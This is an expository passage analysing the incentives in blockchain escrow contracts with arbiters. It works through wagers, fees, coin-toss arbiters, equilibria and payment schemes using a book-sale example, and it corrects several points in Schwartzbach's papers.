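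In UMA, a live oracle system, someone proposes an answer backed by a bond, and the answer stands unless somebody posts a bond to dispute it. The winner of a dispute gets back their own bond plus half of the loser's. According to UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters*, when each side posts 10,000 USDC, the winner collects 15,000 and UMA gets the other 5,000. If the disputer got the proposer's whole bond, a dishonest proposer who had been caught could rush to dispute his own answer and recover everything. That reason for withholding half doesn't apply to the book, because only the buyer can dispute the trade.

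In the escrow contract, however, giving the winner half the loser's stake also allows the full margin of 80 with a wager of 200 instead of 275, and leaves 100 to pay the arbiter. With γ = 0.3, a seller who kept the book averages 200 × 0.3 − 200 × 0.7 = −80 by countering. An honest seller averages 80 more by countering than by forfeiting, and a buyer with the book loses 80 on average by disputing. UMA's page gives no exact formula for setting a bond, but according to the page, a high bond ties up honest proposers' funds and may be more than a disputer can raise.

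### Keeping both wagers

Under Schwartzbach's third rule, the contract instead keeps both wagers whoever wins. A seller who counters therefore loses λ for certain and wins x with probability 1 − γ if honest or γ if cheating. On average, countering gains the honest seller x(1 − γ) − λ and loses the cheat λ − xγ. Both margins equal ½x(1 − 2γ) when λ = x/2. For the book, each party then stakes 50, and the margin is 40 at γ = 0.1, 20 at γ = 0.3 and 5 at γ = 0.45.

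The smaller stake makes it easier to enter a dispute, but at the honest party's expense. A seller who wins against a false complaint ends with 100 − 50 − 20 = 30 instead of 80. If the contract also keeps the buyer's wager when the seller forfeits, a buyer whose book never came pays 50 to get her 100 back. She still prefers that to losing 100, so the theorem still holds.

The ordinary rule can match these margins while returning the winner's wager in full. A wager of x/(2(1 − γ)) gives a margin of ½x(1 − 2γ). That wager is 55.6 at γ = 0.1 and 71.4 at γ = 0.3. Withholding both wagers reduces the upfront wager only slightly when the arbiter is good. The reduction is larger when the arbiter is bad, up to nearly half, but the margin is then small under either rule.

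### Transaction fees

So far every move on the blockchain has been free. Schwartzbach adds a fee τ for each move, except those that happen by default when a party lets a deadline pass. Accepting and forfeiting are therefore free, while sending the book, disputing and countering each cost τ.

The fee τ strengthens some incentives for honesty and weakens others. It adds τ to a cheating seller's loss from countering and to a buyer's loss from disputing a book she has received. But it also takes τ from the seller's gain from sending the book and from an honest seller's gain from countering, which at λ = x falls to x(1 − 2γ) − τ. Schwartzbach shows that the contract has strong security with margin x(1 − 2γ) − τ if λ = x and x − x' is greater than τ.

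On a book priced at 100, a fee of 1 reduces the margin from 80 to 79 if γ = 0.1, and from 2 to 1 if γ = 0.49. A fee of 2 eliminates the margin at γ = 0.49. A better arbiter therefore allows higher fees before the margin disappears.

A slightly smaller wager recovers part of the loss. Since the fee already discourages cheats from countering, the two incentives balance at a wager of x − 2τ instead of x. This gives a margin of (x − τ)(1 − 2γ), subject as before to the limit set by the seller's first move. With γ = 0.45 and τ = 1, a wager of 98 gives a margin of 9.9, and a wager of 100 gives 9. At γ = 0.49, the margins are 1.98 and 1. The margin from the smaller wager exceeds x(1 − 2γ) − τ, which Schwartzbach's paper treats as the most that any wager can achieve. The bound behind that claim has the wrong sign on the fee, but his theorem for λ = x is correct.

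Fees also grow with the number of trades. If each of ten people buys from all the others, they make 90 trades, and using a separate contract for each trade takes at least 90 deposits in total. Schwartzbach's version for n traders adds up what each person owes and is owed. Each trader makes at most three deposits and receives one payout, so ten traders need no more than 40 transactions, including disputes.

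## Why does a coin toss give only weak security?

When an arbiter weighs evidence, an honest seller has better odds in a dispute than a cheat, so the parties can choose a wager that only the honest seller is willing to risk. A coin gives both sellers the same odds. When a complaint arrives, each has an even chance of winning the price x and an even chance of losing the wager λ, so countering is worth

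½x − ½λ = (x − λ)/2

on average. The formula is the same whether the seller mailed the book or kept it. A wager small enough to make an honest seller counter therefore makes a cheat counter too, and a wager large enough to scare off the cheat also scares off the honest seller.

### Why the wager must equal the price

Honest play requires a seller who shipped the book to counter a false complaint, which he will do only if his expected gain from countering, (x − λ)/2, is at least 0. It also requires a seller who kept the book to forfeit, which he will do only if that gain is at most 0. Both conditions hold only when the wager λ equals the price x, where the expected gain is 0. At that wager, honest play is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is Schwartzbach's weak-security theorem for a coin-toss arbiter. His proof merges the two conditions into one inequality, but at γ = ½ that inequality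 holds for every wager, so the conditions must be kept separate to fix λ at x.

The buyer faces the same comparison. If she disputes and the seller counters, she has 200 at stake and gets it back half the time, so she loses 100 on average, the same amount she would lose for certain by accepting. For any wager λ, she gains (x − λ)/2 on average by disputing instead of accepting, just as the seller does by countering instead of forfeiting. A contested toss decides who gets the 100, but the loser's wager goes to neither of them, so when the wager is also 100, their combined gain from contesting is zero.

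The table checks each move of the honest plan, with the other party following it too.

| Who moves, and when | Honest move | Payoff | Payoff from the other move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, at the start | sends | 80 | 0 |
| Buyer with the book | accepts | 50 | 50 |
| Buyer without the book | disputes | 0 | −100 |
| Seller who shipped, facing a dispute | counters | −20 | −20 |
| Seller who kept the book, facing a dispute | forfeits | 0 | 0 |

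With a coin toss, honesty is strictly better at two of the five moves and ties at the other three. Schwartzbach's published tree has only two ties because it lists the payoff for a buyer who disputes a delivered book as −25 instead of 50. The error doesn't affect the wager window for an arbiter that responds to evidence, but with a coin toss it makes the buyer appear to strictly prefer not disputing, when the buyer is in fact indifferent.

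### Theft and no trade

Schwartzbach's paper does not list the other equilibria of the coin-toss contract. Working back through the corrected payoffs gives at least two in which the seller never sends the book.

In the first, the seller keeps the book and plans to counter any dispute, and the buyer accepts whether or not the book arrives. Starting from the last move:

1. A seller facing a dispute averages 0 if he kept the book and −20 if he shipped it, whether he counters or forfeits. Countering every time is therefore a best response.
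2. A buyer without the book loses 100 by accepting. If she disputes, he counters, and she ends with 0 or −200, which averages −100. Accepting is a best response.
3. A buyer with the book gets 50 either way, so accepting is a best response here too.
4. The seller gets 100 by keeping the book and 80 by sending it, so he keeps it.

He ends with 100 and she ends with −100. His threat to counter is credible in the game-theoretic sense, because he loses nothing by carrying it out.

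A buyer can also lose her money this way in escrow contracts that burn deposits, but for a different reason. *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* (Goharshady, 2021) examines contracts in which the buyer deposits twice the price and the seller deposits the price. Each then reports whether the goods arrived, and the contract destroys both deposits if the reports differ. If the price is 100, a seller who has sent nothing can report delivery first. The buyer then loses 100 if she confirms delivery and 200 if she tells the truth, so a rational buyer confirms it. Hiding the reports in commitments doesn't help, because the seller wants her to know what he committed to and can send her the opening.

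Under the coin toss, the buyer loses nothing on average by disputing a theft, but she also gains nothing if the seller is certain to counter. The seller can guarantee that he will counter by committing to it in a second smart contract. If the arbiter were sensitive to evidence and the wager were inside the window, the buyer would still strictly prefer to dispute against a seller who had made this commitment.

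In the second equilibrium, the seller keeps the book and plans to forfeit any dispute, and the buyer disputes whether or not the book arrives. Forfeiting is again as good for the seller as countering. Since he forfeits, disputing gives the buyer 150 instead of 50 if she has the book, and 0 instead of −100 if she doesn't. Since she always disputes, the seller would lose 20 by sending the book and gets 0 by keeping it. The buyer gets her deposit back, but no trade takes place, so she misses a gain of 50 and he misses a gain of 80.

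This second equilibrium is more robust than the other two. Suppose a seller who shipped might give up with probability f, because he is careless or has run out of money. A buyer who has received the book then gets 50 + 100f on average if she disputes and 50 if she accepts, so at f = 1% she gains 1 on average by lying. With an arbiter that errs one time in ten, a false complaint would be profitable only if more than 44% of honest sellers gave up.

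The same doubt makes theft unstable too. If a thief forfeits with probability 1%, a cheated buyer loses 99 on average by disputing and 100 by accepting, so she disputes. When honest and thieving sellers both occasionally forfeit by mistake, the buyer disputes every time, and no seller ships. With the coin-toss arbiter, neither honest trade nor theft is trembling-hand perfect, meaning that neither equilibrium can survive small mistakes of this kind.

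### How the parties break ties

Backward induction does not determine what an indifferent party will do. Theorists often assume that no party is ever indifferent. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021), for example, considers only games in which no two outcomes give a player the same payoff, or equivalently uses a tie-breaking rule and adjusts the payoffs slightly to agree with it. In the coin-toss contract, whether the seller is predicted to ship the book depends on how the payoffs are adjusted.

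Suppose each party has one of three habits when it is indifferent between its options, and each knows the other's habit. An honest party follows the honest plan, a kind party does what is better for the other party, and a spiteful party does what is worse. The table gives the result of each combination at λ = x.

| | Honest buyer | Kind buyer | Spiteful buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest seller** | trade | trade | no shipment, refund |
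| **Kind seller** | no shipment, refund | no shipment, refund | no shipment, refund |
| **Spiteful seller** | trade | theft | no shipment, coin toss |

A kind seller forfeits every dispute, since that saves the buyer 100 at no cost to him. She then has a strict reason to dispute every delivery, so he never ships. A spiteful seller counters every dispute. If the buyer is kind, she lets him have the money whether or not he sent the book, so he keeps both. If she is also spiteful, she disputes everything, so he keeps the book and a coin toss decides who gets the money. Kindness can therefore do as much damage as spite, and only honest habits on both sides lead to trade without help from luck.

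Landis and Schwartzbach call agents "weakly malicious" if they hurt the other party whenever doing so costs them nothing. Under that assumption, the contract ends up in the bottom right corner of the table.

This kind of spite is common enough in laboratories to matter. The meta-analyses in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* found that people destroyed others' payoffs in about 30% of cases. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, two players could each destroy part of the other's money. They did so in almost 40% of decisions when random destruction could hide their choice, and only rarely when everything was visible. Outsiders can't infer from a coin's ruling who lied, but the other trader knows. The experiments therefore show that harming strangers for no gain is a realistic motive, but their rates don't carry over to a trade in which the victim can identify the culprit.

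Auction designers have the same problem. *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang, 2023) studies people with hidden secondary goals, friendly or hostile, that matter only when their main payoffs tie. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If there are two bidders, the one who knows she will lose may prefer to bid 0 instead of her true value, as a favour to the winner, who then pays nothing. The paper proves that a mechanism resists every such goal if and only if truthful reporting is best for the main payoff and nobody can change what others get or pay without changing their own outcome. A take-it-or-leave-it price meets both conditions.

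On average, the coin-toss contract does not give the parties strict incentives. The seller's choice between countering and forfeiting changes the buyer's expected payoff by 100 without changing his own. Likewise, the buyer's choice of whether to accept changes the seller's expected payoff without changing her own.

### A wager slightly off

The ties depend on the wager being exactly equal to the price. A small change in either direction ends trade, but in different ways.

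| Wager | Seller's gain from countering | What happens | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.5, shipped or not | Seller keeps the book, buyer disputes, seller counters | −99.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0, shipped or not | Depends on how they break ties | | |
| 101 | −0.5, shipped or not | Seller keeps the book, buyer disputes, seller forfeits | 0 | 0 |

At 99, a buyer who has the book also gains 0.5 on average by disputing, so a seller who ships should expect a dispute and a coin toss. He averages −19.5 if he sends the book and 0.5 if he keeps it. At 101, the seller forfeits any dispute, so a buyer who has the book can dispute and keep it for free, and sending it would cost the seller 20.

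Under Schwartzbach's published payoff, trade would seem to survive a wager below the price. At λ = 99, a buyer who has the book would expect −24.5 from disputing, so they would accept the book instead.

### Fees

Transaction fees can remove the seller's incentive to deliver even if the wager is right. With a fee of τ = 1 for sending, disputing or countering, and λ = 100, countering a dispute loses the seller 1 on average, so an honest seller forfeits. The buyer can then dispute a delivered book and end with 149, so the seller doesn't send it. Schwartzbach's condition for a working contract is that the fee be less than x(1 − γ) − λγ, which is 0 at these values, so no positive fee satisfies it.

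Reducing the wager by twice the fee makes the parties indifferent again. At λ = x − 2τ = 98, countering gains 1 before the fee and 0 after it. If the seller counters, a buyer with the book gets 150 − 99 − 1 = 50 by disputing, the same as by accepting, and a buyer without it loses 100 either way. Honest trade is an equilibrium again and pays the seller 79, but theft and refusal to trade are also equilibria again. The same adjustment widened an existing margin with an evidence-sensitive arbiter, but with a coin toss it produces only a tie. Because blockchain fees vary with demand, the parties would have to predict the fee exactly when they fix the wager.

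The toss also requires messages, and the model omits their fees. The seller posts a commitment and opens it if he has won, and the buyer posts a bit. If the seller sends his wager and commitment separately, he pays 2.5 fees on average in a contested dispute, and the buyer pays 2. At τ = 1, the seller is indifferent about contesting only if the wager is 95. At that wager, a buyer who has the book averages 50.5 by disputing and 50 by accepting, so no wager supports honest play.

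Putting the seller's wager and commitment in one transaction lowers the average he pays to 1.5 fees per contested toss. The wager that makes him indifferent is then 97, and a buyer who has the book does better by 0.5 if she accepts. But a cheated buyer who expects him to counter now loses 100.5 by disputing and 100 by giving in, so she strictly prefers to let him keep the money. In general, honest play is an equilibrium only if the seller's expected fees in a contested toss are no higher than the buyer's.

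### Beliefs about the coin

A seller's suspicion that the coin is biased is enough to upset the balance, even if the coin is fair. If he thinks he wins with probability w, he expects countering to gain him 200w − 100, which is 2 at 51% and −2 at 49%. He decides whether to counter based on that expected gain, regardless of whether he shipped the book. With an evidence-sensitive arbiter, a seller's confidence depends partly on his conduct, because he knows whether the tracking record will support him.

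The buyer has beliefs too. The table assumes that each party knows what the other thinks.

| Seller's chance of winning, as he sees it | Seller's chance of winning, as she sees it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | Seller keeps the book and the buyer gives up her 100 |
| 51% | 49% | Seller keeps the book and they toss for the 100 |
| 49% | 51% or 49% | Seller keeps the book and forfeits, and the buyer gets a refund |

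In the first row, theft is the only equilibrium. A cheated buyer expects to lose 102 by disputing, so she gives up, and the seller prefers the 100 he gets by stealing to the 80 he would get from an honest sale. In the second row, each party slightly overestimates its chance of winning the toss, and every trade ends in a contested toss. The seller does not ship in any of the cases.

Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. A seller who counters has an even chance of winning or losing 100, so a seller who is even slightly risk-averse will forfeit. The buyer, knowing this, disputes every time. The theorem therefore requires both parties to be exactly risk-neutral. A margin in the expected payoffs would allow for some risk aversion.

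### Other rules for the wagers

If the contract instead gave the losing wager to the winner, countering would be worth ½(x + λ) − ½λ = x/2, whatever the wager. A seller who kept the book would gain 50 on average by countering, so he would never forfeit. The buyer would prefer to dispute in every case, since disputing costs her 50 on average and accepting costs her 100. The seller would then average 30 if he sent the book and 50 if he kept it, so honest play would no longer be an equilibrium, and both weak and strong security would fail. The problem also shows in Schwartzbach's formula for the wager under this rule, (xγ + ε)/(1 − 2γ), whose denominator shrinks to 0 as γ approaches ½.

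More generally, if the winner receives a share s of the loser's wager, countering is worth ½[x − (1 − s)λ], which is 0 when λ = x/(1 − s). For s = ½ and a book priced at 100, each party has to wager 200 to bring that value to 0. The required wager grows without limit as s approaches 1.

If the contract keeps both wagers, a seller who counters always loses λ and wins x half the time, so he is indifferent at λ = x/2, or 50. Honest play is again an equilibrium, with half the stake. But the buyer's payoffs still tie, and both parties can still settle into theft or refuse to trade. The smaller stake makes a dispute cheaper to enter but gives neither party a reason to be honest in it.

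### The case for weak security

Under the theorem, the wager still removes an incentive to lie. Without a wager, a buyer who has the book averages 100 by disputing, which leads to a coin toss for the price, and 50 by accepting. With a wager of 100, she gains nothing by lying if she expects the seller to counter. A person who prefers to be honest therefore loses nothing by it, provided the other party is expected to be honest too.

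People can often agree on one equilibrium among several. Schwartzbach describes a game in which two people win a prize if they pick the same one of four squares, one of them black. Any square would do, but most people pick the black one, called a focal point, because they expect others to. He uses the idea to explain how jurors might vote, but it also suits the coin toss, since the contract's instructions can specify honest play for both parties. However, a party who departs from honest play at one of the three ties loses nothing, whereas a player who departs from the common choice in the squares game loses the prize.

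Both parties prefer honest trade to no trade, so they share an interest in avoiding the no-trade equilibrium. Their interests conflict over theft, which gives the seller 100 instead of the 80 from honest trade. The buyer can protect herself by refusing to sign. If she thinks theft is the only alternative to honest trade, signing gives her 50 with probability p and −100 otherwise, so she signs only if p is above two thirds.

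A habit of honesty could make up for the weak incentive. Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, call a person partially honest if she prefers to tell the truth whenever lying would not get her a better outcome. They show that with three or more people, one such person lets a planner achieve a much wider range of goals, even if the planner doesn't know who it is. If everyone makes the same false report and no single report can change the outcome, the partially honest person switches to the truth, so the false report is not an equilibrium. The problem is harder with two people, and some restrictions remain even if both are partially honest.

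In the escrow contract, honest play is the only equilibrium if both traders are partially honest, but not if only one is. If only the seller is partially honest, a buyer who has the book may still dispute it at no cost, so the seller won't ship. If only the buyer is partially honest, the seller may forfeit everything, which gives the buyer a strict reason to lie.

A preference for honesty that matters only in ties is also outweighed by even the smallest fee, so the preference has to be worth some amount of money. Suppose each dishonest move feels like a loss of 5. With a fee of 1 and a wager of 100, a seller who shipped then loses 1 by countering and 5 by forfeiting, so he counters, and a buyer who has the book prefers accepting it by 6. A modest aversion to dishonesty can therefore make honesty strictly better, which the coin toss alone does not, but the contract cannot check whether a stranger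 has that aversion.

*Mechanism Design with Blockchain Enforcement* (Matsushima and Noda, 2020) describes a "digital court" in which the parties to an agreement vote on who broke it, and a smart contract fines those found guilty. Voters don't care about the verdict, so the court has many equilibria in which it misjudges. To fix this, the paper allows votes anywhere between 0 and 1 and fines voters for disagreeing. If voters think honest voters are more likely than adversarial ones, each ordinary voter wants to vote slightly closer to the truth than the other ordinary voters. Repeating this reasoning leads them all to the correct verdict, even if honest voters are rare.

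The coin toss gives the buyer no such incentive. If the seller counters every dispute, she is indifferent between accepting and disputing, whether or not the book arrived. Let a be the probability that she accepts a delivered book and b the probability that she accepts when nothing came. Sending the book earns the seller 100a − 20 and keeping it earns him 100b, so he sends it only if a exceeds b by at least x'/x, which is 20 percentage points here. A few honest buyers among many indifferent ones won't be enough to make him send it. If he valued the book at 80, the gap would have to be at least 80 points.

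Good habits can also fade unnoticed. While everyone is honest, nobody disputes, so a seller who would counter any complaint earns the same as one who would counter only false ones, and buyers who would give in to a thief earn the same as buyers who wouldn't. If every seller would counter and more than 80% of buyers would give in, keeping the book becomes profitable, even though nobody lost money as the habits changed. The proof that honest play is evolutionarily stable under strong security relied on dishonest moves being costly. A trader's reputation may help to preserve these habits, but it is outside the game tree.

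Relying on the honest equilibrium therefore means hoping that the parties will play the best one. In *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, Whitmeyer (2026) examines a similar habit in economics, where designers replace a complicated mechanism with one in which people report what they know. He proves that this shortcut is always harmless only if the designer assumes that people will play the designer's favourite equilibrium, and calls it a "principle of optimism". In one of his examples, two people do equally well whether both tell the truth or both lie.

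Payments can sometimes replace the optimism. When people have independent private information, Whitmeyer adds side payments that average zero for anyone whose counterparts are truthful and that rule out every equilibrium except the truthful one. His construction starts from a mechanism in which truth-telling is already strictly best, but in the coin toss honest play is only tied for best at three of the five moves.

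## Could any payment rule give strict incentives without evidence?

The ties in the coin-toss contract appeared at one wager, under one rule for splitting the stakes. A designer could instead require unequal deposits, charge for complaints, pay the winner a bonus or add more rounds of offers and replies. None of these changes gives strong security if the arbiter's ruling is independent of what happened to the book.

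### Why every rule fails

Take any contract that the parties use after the seller has shipped or kept the book. The parties send it messages, it may toss coins, and it pays out according to the messages and the coins.

1. When the messages begin, the buyer either has a book worth 150 to her or doesn't, and the seller has either given up a book worth 20 to him or kept it. No message changes that.
2. Only money is still at stake. The parties have the same moves, payments and odds whether or not the book arrived, so they face the same game in both cases. Call it the money game.
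3. If the money game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, the parties play it in both cases, and the seller collects the same amount on average whether he ships or not. Keeping the book saves him 20, so he keeps it.
4. If the money game has several equilibria, honest trade requires the parties to play one of them when the book has arrived and a different one when it hasn't. But playing the same one in both cases is also an equilibrium, and in that one the seller keeps the book.

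Honest trade can therefore be an equilibrium of such a contract, but never the only one.

When a fair toss settles every complaint, the buyer gains the same amount from disputing whether or not she has the book. Suppose she stakes 40 to dispute and gets a bonus of 30 if she wins. Without the book, disputing leaves her 30 ahead or 140 behind, an average of −55, while accepting leaves her at −100, so disputing gains her 45. Having the book adds 150 to both the −55 and the −100, so disputing still gains her 45. If the stake is 200, disputing loses her 35 in both cases. For honest play to be her best choice, the gain from disputing must be positive when she doesn't have the book and negative when she does.

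Schwartzbach proves a version of this for the seller's last move. Let the winner of a dispute gain ω and the loser lose ℓ, for any amounts a designer likes. An honest seller should counter and a cheat should forfeit, so the contract needs

ω(1 − γ) − ℓγ > 0 and ωγ − ℓ(1 − γ) < 0.

Subtracting the second from the first gives (ω + ℓ)(1 − 2γ) > 0. Winning is better than losing only if ω + ℓ is positive, so γ must be below ½. (The paper prints the condition on ω and ℓ with its sign reversed.)

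### What the argument assumes

Step 2 works because a party's payoff is the value of the item plus money, so the item's value cancels when she compares two moves. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. The payoffs used so far assume quasilinear preferences and risk-neutral parties.

A coin toss still fails to give strict incentives if buyers are not risk neutral. People usually tolerate a given risk better when they are richer, and a buyer who has the book is richer than one who was cheated. Suppose a buyer has 900 left after paying and cares about percentage changes in her wealth (logarithmic utility). A fair toss for 100 is then as bad for her as a certain loss of 5.6. If she also has a book that she counts as 150 of wealth, the toss is only as bad as losing 4.8. So if a stake makes a cheated buyer just willing to gamble, a buyer who has the book and lies about it will be more than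 willing.

The argument fails for a buyer who is averse to lying, because the aversion lowers the payoff from disputing only if the buyer has the book. An aversion worth 5 could therefore make honesty strictly better in the coin-toss contract. This difference in payoffs comes from the buyer's character, and no payment rule can create it.

### Payment schemes

The general model in Schwartzbach's paper on payment schemes covers any finite game whose players always know the earlier moves. When the game ends, an outside observer sees one of a fixed set of symbols, such as "ruling against the buyer", with probabilities that depend on how the game ended. A payment scheme charges or pays each player according to the symbol. Three matrices describe the result:

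- U holds the players' original payoffs, with a row for each player and a column for each ending.
- Φ holds the probabilities of the symbols, with a row for each symbol and a column for each ending.
- Λ holds the payments, with a row for each player and a column for each symbol. An entry is the amount that player loses when that symbol appears, and a negative entry is compensation.

A player's average loss after a given ending is the loss for each symbol times its probability, added up, which is an entry of the product ΛΦ. The new payoffs are therefore

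E = U − ΛΦ.

Schwartzbach proves that some Λ exists for every possible E if and only if Φ is left-invertible, which means that no column of Φ is a weighted sum of the others. This requires the observer to see at least as many different symbols as the game has endings. He concludes that a designer can do anything only if the contract can essentially determine what happened.

In the simple trade, the seller sends or doesn't, and the buyer then pays or refuses. The arbiter rules only if the buyer refuses, and its error rate is ε. For this trade, Φ has three rows and four columns.

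| Symbol | Not sent, buyer pays | Not sent, buyer refuses | Sent, buyer refuses | Sent, buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade accepted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ruling against the buyer | 0 | ε | 1 − ε | 0 |
| Ruling against the seller | 0 | 1 − ε | ε | 0 |

(The paper swaps the labels of the two rulings, which doesn't affect its numbers.)

The outer columns are equal whatever the arbiter's quality, so this Φ is never left-invertible. The contract cannot fine a buyer who pays for a missing book without also fining one who pays for a delivered book. But a designer needs only an E in which honest play is strictly best, not every possible E, and this requires the two columns for a refusal to differ. At ε = ½ both are (0, ½, ½), so a buyer who refuses to pay loses the same amount on average whether or not the book came.

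The columns can all differ without being independent, contrary to Schwartzbach's remark. If one ending produces symbols with probabilities halfway between those of two others, its average payment must also be halfway between theirs, even though all three columns differ.

The intended strategy must not involve random choices, because nobody can tell from a single game whether a player randomized. The same difficulty appeared with the parties' secret bits.

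Linear programming can determine whether a suitable payment scheme exists for a particular game and set of symbols, because each requirement on the payments is a linear inequality. If a scheme exists, it finds the cheapest one. Schwartzbach proves that the problem is exactly as hard as linear programming in general, which computers solve efficiently. He conjectures that no efficient method exists for games with hidden moves.

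### How deposits grow as the arbiter gets worse

Schwartzbach's deposits of 225 and about 56, for an item worth 50 to the seller and an arbiter that errs one time in ten, come from requiring every dishonest move to cost at least 100. Refusing to pay saves the buyer 100. If the item came, she must therefore lose 200 on average by refusing, and if it didn't, she should lose nothing. Let a be her loss when the arbiter rules against her and b her loss when it rules against the seller:

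0.9a + 0.1b = 200
0.1a + 0.9b = 0

The solution is a = 225 and b = −25, so she deposits 225 and receives 25 in compensation if she wins. The same method gives a deposit of 56.25 for the seller, who receives 6.25 if he wins.

For an error rate ε, the buyer's deposit is 2x(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which equals x + x/(1 − 2ε). The seller's is x'(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Both grow without limit as ε approaches ½. The last column shows how much of the buyer's compensation the seller's deposit does not cover.

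| Error rate ε | Buyer's deposit | Seller's deposit | Buyer's compensation if she wins | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 225 | 56.25 | 25 | none |
| 0.4 | 600 | 150 | 400 | 250 |
| 0.45 | 1,100 | 275 | 900 | 625 |
| 0.49 | 5,100 | 1,275 | 4,900 | 3,625 |

In this example, the payments under Schwartzbach's formula require extra funding once the error rate ε exceeds 0.2. Either the seller must deposit as much as the buyer's compensation, or an outsider must make up the difference. At an error rate of 0.49, that compensation is 4,900 for a trade of 100.

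Schwartzbach also proves a lower bound for any scheme that pays for itself. In a game with n players and s symbols, the largest deposit must be at least a fixed amount for the game plus a term proportional to δ√n/s, where δ is the margin by which dishonest moves must lose. The bound depends on the number of symbols but not on their reliability, so it doesn't capture the growth in the table.

A direct calculation for a single buyer shows how far apart her payments under the two rulings must be. To have a margin of δ, refusing to pay must cost her at least x + δ on average if the item came and at most x − δ if it didn't, so the two averages must differ by at least 2δ. Whether the item came changes the probability of each ruling by only 1 − 2ε, so the gap between her payments under the two rulings must be at least 2δ/(1 − 2ε). For a margin of 100, that is 250 at ε = 0.1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.49,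 which are the sums of her deposit and her compensation in the table.

The escrow contract is subject to the same constraint, but it sets the wager equal to the price, so the margin shrinks to x(1 − 2γ).

### Accuracy and sensitivity

Schwartzbach's papers use one error rate, γ, for both honest and cheating sellers, but in practice the two rates may differ. Using separate rates goes beyond his analysis but relies on the same algebra. Let p be the probability that the seller wins a dispute if he shipped the book, and q the probability that he wins if he kept it. With a single error rate, p = 1 − γ and q = γ.

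Countering is worth px − (1 − p)λ to an honest seller and qx − (1 − q)λ to a cheat. The difference between the two is

(p − q)(x + λ).

This also equals the honest seller's gain from countering plus the cheat's loss from countering, so both can be positive only if p > q. A buyer with the book must also lose more by disputing than by paying, which requires p(x + λ) > x. Together, these conditions put the wager below xp/(1 − p) and above both xq/(1 − q) and x(1 − p)/p. Such a wager exists if and only if p is greater than both q and ½.

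| Arbiter | p | q | Wagers that work at a price of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 11.1 to 900 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Coin weighted towards sellers | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| Lenient towards sellers | 0.8 | 0.55 | 122.2 to 400 |
| Harsh towards sellers | 0.3 | 0.1 | none |

The weighted coin can look accurate. If 95 of every 100 disputed sellers had shipped, its rulings would be correct 77% of the time, and an arbiter that always ruled for the seller would be correct 95% of the time. Neither arbiter deters cheating, because a seller who didn't ship is as likely to win as one who did.

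Strict incentives are possible even though the lenient arbiter lets a cheating seller win more often than he loses. At a wager of 200, an honest seller gains 40 on average by countering, a cheating seller loses 35, and a buyer who disputes a delivered book loses 140. The usual wager of 100 is too small. A cheating seller then gains 10 on average by countering, and a cheated buyer loses 110 on average by disputing but only 100 by giving up, so she gives up and the seller keeps both the book and the money.

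The harsh arbiter fails only because both parties stake the same amount. It rules against an honest seller seven times in ten, so equal wagers of 100 tempt the buyer to lie and deter the seller from countering. Suppose instead that the buyer stakes 300 and the seller 25. On average, an honest seller now gains 12.5 by countering, a cheating seller loses 12.5, and a buyer who has the book loses 20 more by disputing than by accepting. Unequal wagers can thus work even when p is ½ or less, but p must always exceed q.

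An arbiter that is usually wrong is still useful if everyone knows it. If it errs nine times in ten, whichever party is honest, a contract that pays the party it rules against will pay the wrong party only one time in ten. When the error rate doesn't depend on who is honest, ½ is the only rate that rules out strict incentives.

A detector that misses most cheating can also support strict incentives. Schwartzbach applies payment schemes to protocols in which several parties compute a result from their private data without revealing it to one another. The protocols detect cheating with some probability ε and never accuse an honest party. If cheating is worth u, a deposit of (u + δ)/ε is enough to make a cheater lose δ on average. For u = 20 and δ = 5, the deposit is 250 if the protocol catches one cheater in ten and 2,500 if it catches one in a hundred.

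### Errors in court

The economics of law has a parallel result. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998), a survey of the field, describes a model that Ivan Png used in 1986 and that Polinsky and Shavell used in *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law* (1989). In this model, a person either obeys the law or breaks it, and courts sometimes acquit the guilty or convict the innocent. Both kinds of error reduce compliance.

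Wrongful convictions may seem to add to the fear of the law, but they weaken the reason to obey it. Suppose breaking the law is worth g, the fine is f, and a court convicts the guilty with probability G and the innocent with probability I. An offender gets g − Gf on average and an innocent person gets −If, so breaking the law pays if

g > (G − I)f.

If courts convict 70% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent, a fine of 1,000 deters any offence worth less than 600. The threshold drops to 500 if they instead convict either 20% of the innocent or only 60% of the guilty. If they convict both groups at the same rate, no fine deters anyone.

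The difference in conviction rates between guilty and innocent defendants, G − I, equals p − q in a dispute, because a seller who wins corresponds to an acquitted defendant. The fine follows the same rule as the deposits, so if the rates differ by only 2 percentage points, deterring an offence worth 100 takes a fine of more than 5,000.

Schwartz contrasts this with models in which people choose how careful to be. A driver who fears a wrongful finding of negligence may drive more slowly than is socially best, because each reduction in speed lowers her chance of losing in court. Others reply that she has no such reason if she must pay only for harm that the extra care would have prevented. A dispute over a missing book resembles the yes-or-no model, but a roof repair can be done more or less well. If an arbiter responds to evidence but sometimes errs, a roofer might do more work than the contract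 requires to lower his chance of losing. A coin toss gives him no reason to do even the required work, because better work does not improve his odds.

### Contracts that destroy the deposits

Contracts that burn deposits, like the one that Goharshady examined, do without an arbiter. For a book priced at 100, the buyer deposits 200 and the seller 100. If they report at the same time whether the book arrived, the contract changes their money as follows:

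| Reports | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both report delivery | −100 | +100 |
| Both report no delivery | 0 | 0 |
| The reports differ | −200 | −100 |

If one party tells the truth, the other loses at least 100 by lying. A seller who expects truthful reports gets 80 by shipping and 0 by keeping the book. Honest play therefore has a margin of 80 against a single deviator, which the coin toss does not provide. A margin of 80 is the most the escrow contract could offer for this book with a perfect arbiter.

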